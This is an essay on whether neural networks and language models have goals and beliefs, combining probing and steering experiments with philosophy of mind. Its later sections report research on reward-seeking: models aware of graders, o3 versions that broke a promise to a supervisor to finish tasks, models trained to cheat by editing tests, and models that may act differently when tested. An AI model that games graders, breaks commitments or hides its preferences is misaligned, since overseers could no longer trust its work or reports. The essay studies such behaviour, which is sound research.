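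About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. The contrast was smaller in a second test, which averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the channels changed the probabilities of moves by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place.

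The most striking experiment altered a single number. The researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, in channel 55, to +5.5, at a point on the grid that corresponded to an empty part of the maze. The network often walked there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how readily the network would walk directly to each square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

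Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t correct steps, so the score is a typical probability for one step. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with edits to channel 55 alone and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, which suggests the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

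Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal and the edit as retargeting the network. But "the goal" can mean the cheese or the state of pursuing it, and finding a representation of the cheese's position isn't the same as finding what makes the network go there. Of the cases in the cheese and key table, this experiment looks most like changing the cheese's position on the map. Someone who wants cheese and comes to think it is by the door will walk to the door without any change in what they want.

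Several of the researchers' own results support this interpretation. They calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations for the same maze without cheese. When they subtracted this vector as the network ran, the network often behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese, though in a few mazes it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. A vector for wanting cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector did not make the network any more likely to go for the cheese. This makes sense if the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain spot, which the network already had, but it is puzzling if the vector carries the strength of a desire. A high activation did not guarantee pursuit either, since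 the network sometimes ignored the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

A defender of the goal interpretation could answer that the network uses the cheese's position only to go there. The channels might then resemble the honeybee's dance, meaning both "cheese here" and "come here". The experiments don't rule this out. To distinguish a description from a goal, researchers could train a network that must approach the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others, depending on a signal. If the same channels still tracked the cheese when the network was avoiding it, they would be descriptive, and the researchers could look for the goal in the parts of the network that registered the signal. In the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the tendency to approach cheese may simply be part of the weights.

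Their "top-right vector" is a better candidate for a goal state. They opened a path to the extreme top-right of a maze, recorded the activations, and subtracted those for the original maze. Adding the resulting vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, and they suggest that it raises the priority of going there. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But the two mazes differed in whether a path led to the corner, so the vector may encode that the corner is reachable. Subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there, which is surprising if the vector normally sets the corner's priority.

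### A Sokoban agent's plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The agent's designers gave it no model of how the game works and no procedure for searching through moves. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through the layers three times before each move.

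The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square, so it had just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, and adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped.

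When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent dropped a route that looked good but was blocked, or changed which target it would push a box to. To test whether extra time improved the plans, the researchers kept the agent still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers. During those runs, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. The agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same point in training as the probes began to work well.

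The arrows might only be forecasts that the agent does not use. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one, and made 200 versions of each type. In one type the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in the other it had to push a box along one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to each square on the short route. They also added the probe's direction for the arrow leading along the long route at the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

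| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely among the untrained probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes did much better in every layer. The directions therefore have directive content by Shea's standard, because their function is to move the agent along a route and changing them changes the route it takes. The probes also predict more than the next action, since an arrow can concern a step the agent will take many moves later, and the agent still finished the puzzle after the edits.

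But in every successful case, the agent still put the boxes on the targets, and the edits only made it take a longer route. This is useful evidence that the agent as a whole works towards the same outcome when one route is closed, but not that it has an internal state representing that outcome. All the levels have the same objective, so they provide no contrasting examples for a probe of that objective.

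The target the agent chooses for a particular box comes closer to counting as a goal. It differs between levels, the agent can revise it, and it determines where the box should end up. Researchers could edit the agent's plan so that it ends at another target, then check whether the agent finds a workable route for that box and reassigns the others. This would test for a subgoal, meaning an outcome the agent pursues as part of solving the level.

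### A language model that walks to "G"

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned a single game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a general language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a similar setting. The prompt contains a grid drawn in text, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal square, and an instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in words and then outputs one move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route between any two points.

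The researchers recorded activations at the tokens just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. They trained probes to classify a square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid, given an activation and the square's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units did best in 11-by-11 grids, where it classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Its best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

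Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the probes to suggest that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the linear probe is another possible reason. For each label, it computes

score = w · h + ax + by + c

where h is the activation, x and y are the square's coordinates, and the other letters are learned weights. Within any one grid, w · h is the same for every square, so the score changes only along a straight slope across the grid. The label with the highest score at each square wins, which means that each label can cover only one block with straight edges. Such a probe can't draw scattered walls, however the model encodes them. A fairer comparison would give each square its own linear probe, as Bush and colleagues in effect did with the shared layout of their network.

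Next, the researchers tested whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded map. They placed the agent and the goal at the probe's best guesses, calculated the shortest routes on that map, and checked each move against them. On average, 82.5% of moves fitted. This alone is not strong evidence that the model acts on the map, because more of its moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. The map is mainly useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. A mistaken belief about the grid could produce this pattern. But many moves suit more than one goal position, so we would need to know how often the model's mistakes would fit a map with errors in random places. Allowing up to ten candidate positions raised the fit above that of the real grid, but it also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

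The patching experiments were less encouraging. The researchers made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23. They tried this at all the grid tokens, at only the altered squares, and at the tokens before and after the reasoning where the probes had worked. In 456 runs, patching a single layer never changed the move. Patching all layers at once did, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. In 144 control runs, where the same move was right in both grids, patching did not make the moves worse.

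Despite these results, the model presumably uses the goal's position, since it could hardly have found its way otherwise. Attention lets it read the grid at every layer, so a patch at one layer leaves other copies intact. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer does work, but this is unsurprising because it is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiments don't support the idea that the map decoded before the reasoning controls the move. That map may be a summary that the model hardly uses, because it can read the grid again.

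Even a successful patch would not have revealed a goal. The prompt names the square G and gives its position in the grid, so a probe that finds G's position has found the model's belief about where G is, though researchers call the square "the goal". The model might form the same belief if the prompt told it to stay away from G. The prompt also told the model to reach G in every probing experiment, so no probe could have learned to detect that instruction, let alone whether the model had adopted it.

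Arghal and colleagues also decoded upcoming moves from the model's activations. Their best decoder predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The model has usually chosen a move by the end of the reasoning, so the 66.5% mostly reflects a decision already made. From the activations before the reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. These longer predictions are more interesting because they suggest a rough plan. However, the researchers did not test whether editing the plan changes the model's moves, so it could be only a forecast, unlike the Sokoban agent's arrows.

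Researchers could look for a goal by changing the task slightly. The grid could contain two marked squares, G and H, and the prompt could say which to reach. A probe would have to predict the chosen letter wherever the squares were, including in prompts that mention one letter and then withdraw the instruction. Researchers could then switch the feature from G to H. If the model headed for H, went around any walls, and followed H when they moved it, the feature would meet all three conditions.

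The same method might explain an odd behaviour in the model. In some grids, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Nobody has tested whether this behaviour comes from a state that represents getting the key as an outcome or from a habit of moving towards keys.

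### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such experiment can settle what a system's goal is, because goal-directedness is not an objective property. In their view, measuring it shows only how well some formal model of agents fits the system. They accept that such models can be useful if researchers state the assumptions.

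Their most general argument is about how finely to describe a goal. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, food, or cheese that it can eat now. We could describe each goal by a list of statements that would be true if the mouse achieved it. We can always add another statement to the list, and the mouse's behaviour so far will usually fit both the longer list and the original. For example, a tennis player who wins may have wanted simply to win, or to win within a certain time.

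The indeterminacy of the frog's "fly" also applies to goals, and the replies are similar. Experiments can rule out many descriptions of a goal. The maze network's training left open whether it had learned to pursue the cheese or the corner, and moving the cheese showed that neither description was enough. Further tests could show whether it would pursue anything yellow. No finite set of tests will leave exactly one description, but some descriptions will still be wrong, and a vague fact about a system's goal is still a fact about the system. A rough answer is often enough. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may need to know whether its goal is to pass the tests or to write a working program, but not which kind of working program it would prefer.

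Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the agent. A mouse might be searching for cheese even if it registers only that it is looking for something yellow. Dretske, Millikan and Shea would agree that activations alone do not determine content, but they would not infer that content depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard add that systems may pursue the same goal through different internal states. This is a reason not to assume that a probe for one system will work on another, but each system could still have its own state representing the goal.

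More troublingly, an agent might bring about an outcome without representing it, as Watt's governor does. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found mouse cells that track how far the animal has progressed through a task, whatever the goal. A mouse could perform well by following the task's structure one step at a time. If language models work like this, a search for goal features might find only features that track the current stage of a task.

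In an experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. The data for each task came from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but the probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that a goal can be implemented in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

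The failure has a simpler explanation if the networks had more than one layer. Consider a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input x by a and then by b:

output = b × a × x

Suppose one task is to give an output with the same sign as x, and the other is to give the opposite sign. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. No weighted sum of a and b separates the two pairs, which is the problem that linear probes had with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply two weights, but larger networks are harder. Ten hidden units can appear in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, and 1,000 examples cover very few of them. Yet anyone could identify the task by giving the network an input of 1 and looking at the sign of the output. The weights contain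 the information, and the probes failed to extract it. (If the networks had only one layer, the weights would describe the boundary between the classes directly, and the failure would more likely come from the choice of tasks or the training.)

The experiment also did not test for a goal. Each network learned to classify points from labelled examples, and its outputs did not affect its later inputs. On Butlin's account, such a network, like AlexNet, has a function but no goal.

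The result also does not carry over to the probes that researchers normally use. A probe of activations usually compares different states of one network, where each number keeps the same role from one input to the next. Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on a single agent, so the many possible arrangements of its weights made no difference. Even Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, whose 2024 method Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, trained their classifiers on activations.

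The experiment is more relevant to goals that never vary within a network, such as the Sokoban agent's aim of getting boxes onto targets. To find a feature for such a goal, a researcher would have to compare networks with different goals. If each network had started from its own random weights, their activations would be as hard to align as their weights. Networks trained further from the same starting point should be easier to compare. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe, for instance, still worked on models that had received more training.

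## Whether beliefs and goals need inner representations at all

Searching a network for a goal feature makes sense only if having a goal requires something like a goal feature. Many philosophers deny that it does, and they say the same of beliefs. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But no part of the program explicitly represented the idea that the queen should come out early. The tendency came from many calculations combined. If the program really did think this, it did so without an internal state with that content for a probe to find.

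### Belief as the best interpretation

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its needs or purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has those beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

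Brooks thought his robots' purposes existed only in the observer's description, but Dennett thought the patterns such descriptions pick out are real. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. The broker could have placed the same order through many other movements, and the Martians would miss what all of these have in common, which a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures.

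Donald Davidson and David Lewis held related views, known as interpretationism. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about a person and has to "solve for the rest", meaning the person's beliefs, desires and language. As Chalmers points out, Lewis's interpreter can therefore look inside the head. So an interpretationist can accept probes as evidence while denying that a belief has to be a separate internal state.

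A standard objection is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that two nephews regularly visit a rich aunt, and that each visits whenever

p × m + a > c

where p is his confidence that visiting will earn him an inheritance, m is how much he wants the money, a is how much he enjoys her company, and c is the trouble of the journey. Let p be 0.5 and c be 3 for both. One nephew cares only about the money (m = 10, a = 0) and the other only about the aunt (m = 0, a = 5). Both get a total of 5, so both visit, and an observer cannot tell them apart.

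Interpretationists can reply that behaviour includes what the nephews *would* do in other circumstances. If they learn that the aunt has left everything to charity, p falls to 0. The first nephew's total then falls to 0 and he stays at home, while the second's remains 5. Some ambiguity may survive every such test, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from similar cases that there is no objective fact about a system's goal. But the nephews' case shows that changing a belief can easily reveal a motive hidden in ordinary behaviour.

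Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that something inside each nephew makes these predictions true. For Fodor, believing something means having an internal representation with that content, which functions as a belief in the person's thinking. Dretske adds that the content must help explain the behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings doesn't explain why the glass breaks. If the content of beliefs were equally irrelevant to behaviour, we couldn't explain what people do by what they believe.

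Fodor also replied to the chess example, arguing that a program has to represent the positions it evaluates but need not represent the rules it follows. He took "bringing the queen out early" to describe how the program works rather than a thought it uses in its calculations. This seems right about the program, and a network's standing tendencies may likewise have no activation of their own for a probe to find.

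### Dispositions without a required format

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, goes further than Lewis in setting internal structure aside. On his view, having a belief is just having a certain pattern of dispositions to act, feel and infer. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be equally extraverted, whatever their brain was like.

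Schwitzgebel's main argument is practical. If some people had our dispositions but a different internal architecture, and we called their state "schmelief" instead of belief, we would soon want a third word for what the two states have in common, because we mostly care about what people will do, feel and infer. He thinks "belief" should be that word. Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account should describe the structures underlying these dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be a science of human belief, and that a general account must also cover aliens and machines.

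The critics' argument from how people change their minds is better than their appeal to science. When someone changes her mind, what she says, buys and infers usually change together, and a single internal state that affects all three would explain why. Schwitzgebel can accept this explanation for humans without making that state part of what a belief is. But if a machine's dispositions come from several separate mechanisms, they may not change together in new situations, so its architecture matters for predicting what it will do.

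Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes conscious experience, so he introduces a separate term, belief*, for machines. A language model has a belief* if it gives a consistent answer when asked, uses that answer where it is relevant, draws the obvious inferences, rarely contradicts itself and keeps to the answer unless it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model said iron, listed the elements in order and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. By his conditions, it had no belief* about which element was correct. Current models are much more consistent, but the same test can still show where they lack beliefs*.

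### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could talk just like, say, his Aunt Bertha for up to an hour. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to that length that someone could have with her, and store them as a tree. Whenever the user types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

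The machine has no state that corresponds to the belief that Paris is in France. The fact appears separately in each of the many branches where it matters, and only the machine's position in the tree changes during a conversation. A researcher could not alter the belief about Paris by editing this position without also changing the rest of the conversation.

Dennett replied that nobody could build the machine. If each of 100 points in a conversation allowed just ten sensible continuations, the tree would have 10^100 branches, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block's point still works as an objection to theories of what intelligence or belief *is*, since these should be correct even for machines that nobody could build. Dennett's reply is stronger when we want to infer something about real machines from their behaviour. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each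 stores about 10^12 bits, far too few for Block's tree. If it converses well about unfamiliar topics, it must be reusing parts of its computation, although its conversation doesn't show which parts or what they represent.

### Egan's view of content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that there are internal representations but thinks that their everyday content depends partly on scientists' purposes. One of her examples is a theory of how the brain guides a hand towards an object. In simplified form, the brain computes

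movement = target position − hand position

If the target is at (30, 40) and the hand is at (10, 25), subtracting the hand's position from the target's gives (20, 15). Egan argues that the theory of the computation needs only this subtraction. Saying that the result represents how far away a *cup* is adds what she calls an intentional gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability that scientists want to explain. If another system used the same subtraction for a different purpose, the gloss would be different.

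On Egan's view, a truth direction is a real feature of a network, with causes and effects, but calling its content "truth" or "what most people accept" is partly a choice. The choice still matters to a developer who wants to know what the direction will do when the majority is wrong, because one gloss will predict this better than the other. Egan can agree, since the prediction depends on facts about the computation and its surroundings. Her view therefore does not make it correct to call every decodable feature a belief.

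### Applying the dispute to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of all the main theories. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, share structure with some of the things they represent, and were selected by training. But beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have these dispositions inconclusive. A model that behaves quite differently when a question is reworded is hard to interpret as pursuing any one goal.

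One reply to the apparent instability of a model's answers is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains why the answers change. On the second reply, the changing answers would count as evidence of lying, so defending it requires a test that distinguishes pleasing someone from telling them the truth. Agents that write and debug software over many steps now provide far more behaviour to interpret, although most of their goals come from the user's prompt.

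Chalmers calls the attempt to find a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes "propositional interpretability". As a long-term project, he proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list these attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ordinary probes fall well short of this because researchers must choose each proposition in advance. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made some progress in 2024 by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, these could identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a separate probe for it.

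Chalmers thinks the sentences in the log can be correct as long as the system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. He does not assume that the network stores anything like those sentences. In this respect he is closer to Dennett than to Fodor, although he expects theories of content to use both the information a state carries and its effects.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for cases where the dispute about real beliefs would be a distraction. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions, would have a quasi-desire to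 learn more about those people. The post also holds that philosophers must eventually determine which systems have real beliefs and desires.

The ELIZA objection is weaker than it looks. A short list of ELIZA's rules predicts its replies better than interpreting it as curious does, so that interpretation adds nothing. For a coding agent, however, "it thinks the file is in this folder" may be the shortest accurate way to predict what it will do. The second objection still holds, because the term "quasi-belief" leaves open what real belief requires.

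Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too crude to identify beliefs. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and plan the defence on that basis, without believing it. Acceptance can guide what someone says and infers, and it can be fairly coherent, so it may satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's four-part test. Belief, unlike acceptance, responds to evidence and stays the same when the practical stakes change. To tell which state a model is in, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how it behaves.

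Friedman and Duede therefore recommend starting with behaviour in many different settings. They cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on topics such as single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the topic, a result that is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

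A researcher can vary the stakes and read a probe at the same time. A belief probe should give much the same reading whether the model is defending a client or placing a bet. Friedman and Duede's objection therefore applies only to probes tested on isolated statements. They acknowledge that testing behaviour also has a weakness, since models may act differently when they detect a test.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

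In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied disagreements between what a model answers and what a probe finds. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and trained linear probes on the last layer to judge whether an answer was correct. Some researchers had described such disagreements as lying. Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

- confabulation, in which the answer is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain
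- "deception", in which the answer is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right
- heterogeneity, in which the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others

The word "deception" is in quotation marks because a model could show this pattern without intending to mislead. Most disagreements were of the other two kinds. The confident contradictions were common only in CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors.

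| GPT-J's accuracy | Search questions (BoolQ) | Science exams (SciQ) | True and false claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The last row comes from averaging the two probabilities:

p = λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(answer)

with λ chosen on separate examples. The average did better than the probe alone, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed. The comparison also favoured the probes, which had learned from labelled examples while the models had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

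In cases of confabulation, the model's internal state is uncertain but its answer sounds more confident than it should, so there may be no contrary belief to find. In cases of heterogeneity, the model seems to reach answers by more than one route, and we have no particular reason to treat either the probe's output or the model's answer as the belief. Schwitzgebel would call many such cases in-between. Only the confident contradictions between probe and answer suggest that a model believes one thing and outputs another, and even then the probe may be wrong.

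In later experiments, truth probes did not always match the facts when the model's answer contradicted them. Yang and Jia's probes seemed to follow the model's judgment at that moment, and Ying and colleagues' probes did little better than chance when a model gave in to a user. A match between a probe and an answer therefore does not show that the model is sincere.

Probes have also found information that models don't state. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, the automated process that scores its work, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Probes also showed that Claude Fable 5 distinguished environments where cheating was easier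 from those where it was harder. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a disagreement between a probe and an answer.

When a probe and an answer conflict, neither settles what the model believes, but the model's behavior can help. Suppose an agent says a file is in one folder and a probe indicates another. If the agent opens the second folder when it needs the file, and recovers sensibly when the file isn't there, the probe was probably right about the agent's belief. If it opens the first folder, the answer was sincere and the probe had found something other than the belief.

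### Finding a goal by changing a belief

A model that wants to do what its developers intend and one that wants to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell such goals apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested what models pursue by changing what they believe.

To separate the two motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other copy's said the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because models sometimes treated a preference stated in the prompt as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted. They then gave both copies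 ordinary coding tasks.

An earlier version of the experiment, with only one party's preference in the documents, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other blocks this inference. If R is the rate of some behaviour, the researchers measure the difference between the copies as

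gap = logit R(grader favours it, rival opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes it, rival favours it)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They give reasons to blame that model's training, but the failure leaves some doubt about how reliable the method is.

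They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so better absorption of documents alone does not explain the rise.

In one test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the opposite.

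| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding choice, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

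These results support the claim that the late version of o3 was partly pursuing the grader's approval, at least on tasks like these. The model keeps aiming for the grader's approval but changes its methods when its beliefs change, as something with a goal should. But the experiment does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. It also cannot rule out that something unmeasured, such as written guidelines, influences the model more than the grader does.

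The method also depends on the planted beliefs. The extra training may change a model in other ways, and the models did not always recall the planted facts when they were relevant. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to the grader or not have absorbed the documents. A sufficiently capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as requiring a model to represent its grader, but their experiment does not locate that representation or need to. The result would be the same if the model represented the grader with one direction, with several backup copies, or in a form that no linear probe could read. The experiment therefore cannot show which internal state to monitor. It does suggest that there is some shared structure to find, because documents about graders would change nothing in Block's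 machine, where each reply is already written.

A probe can provide evidence about a single run, before the model acts and without retraining it. Højmark and colleagues' method compares rates over hundreds of runs, so it cannot show why a model broke its promise in any one of them. A probe may also reveal that the model has detected a grader even when this does not affect its behaviour. But an accurate probe for this would not show whether the model was trying to please the grader, trying to avoid its attention or merely registering that it was there.

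Researchers could combine the two methods by applying a grader probe to both copies of the late o3 as they decide whether to keep their promise. They could then remove the probe's direction, controlling for other damage. If the large difference between the copies shrank while their coding ability and their answers to questions about graders stayed the same, the direction would probably be part of what makes the model seek approval. If the difference remained, the model would still be seeking approval, but the probe would not have identified the state responsible.
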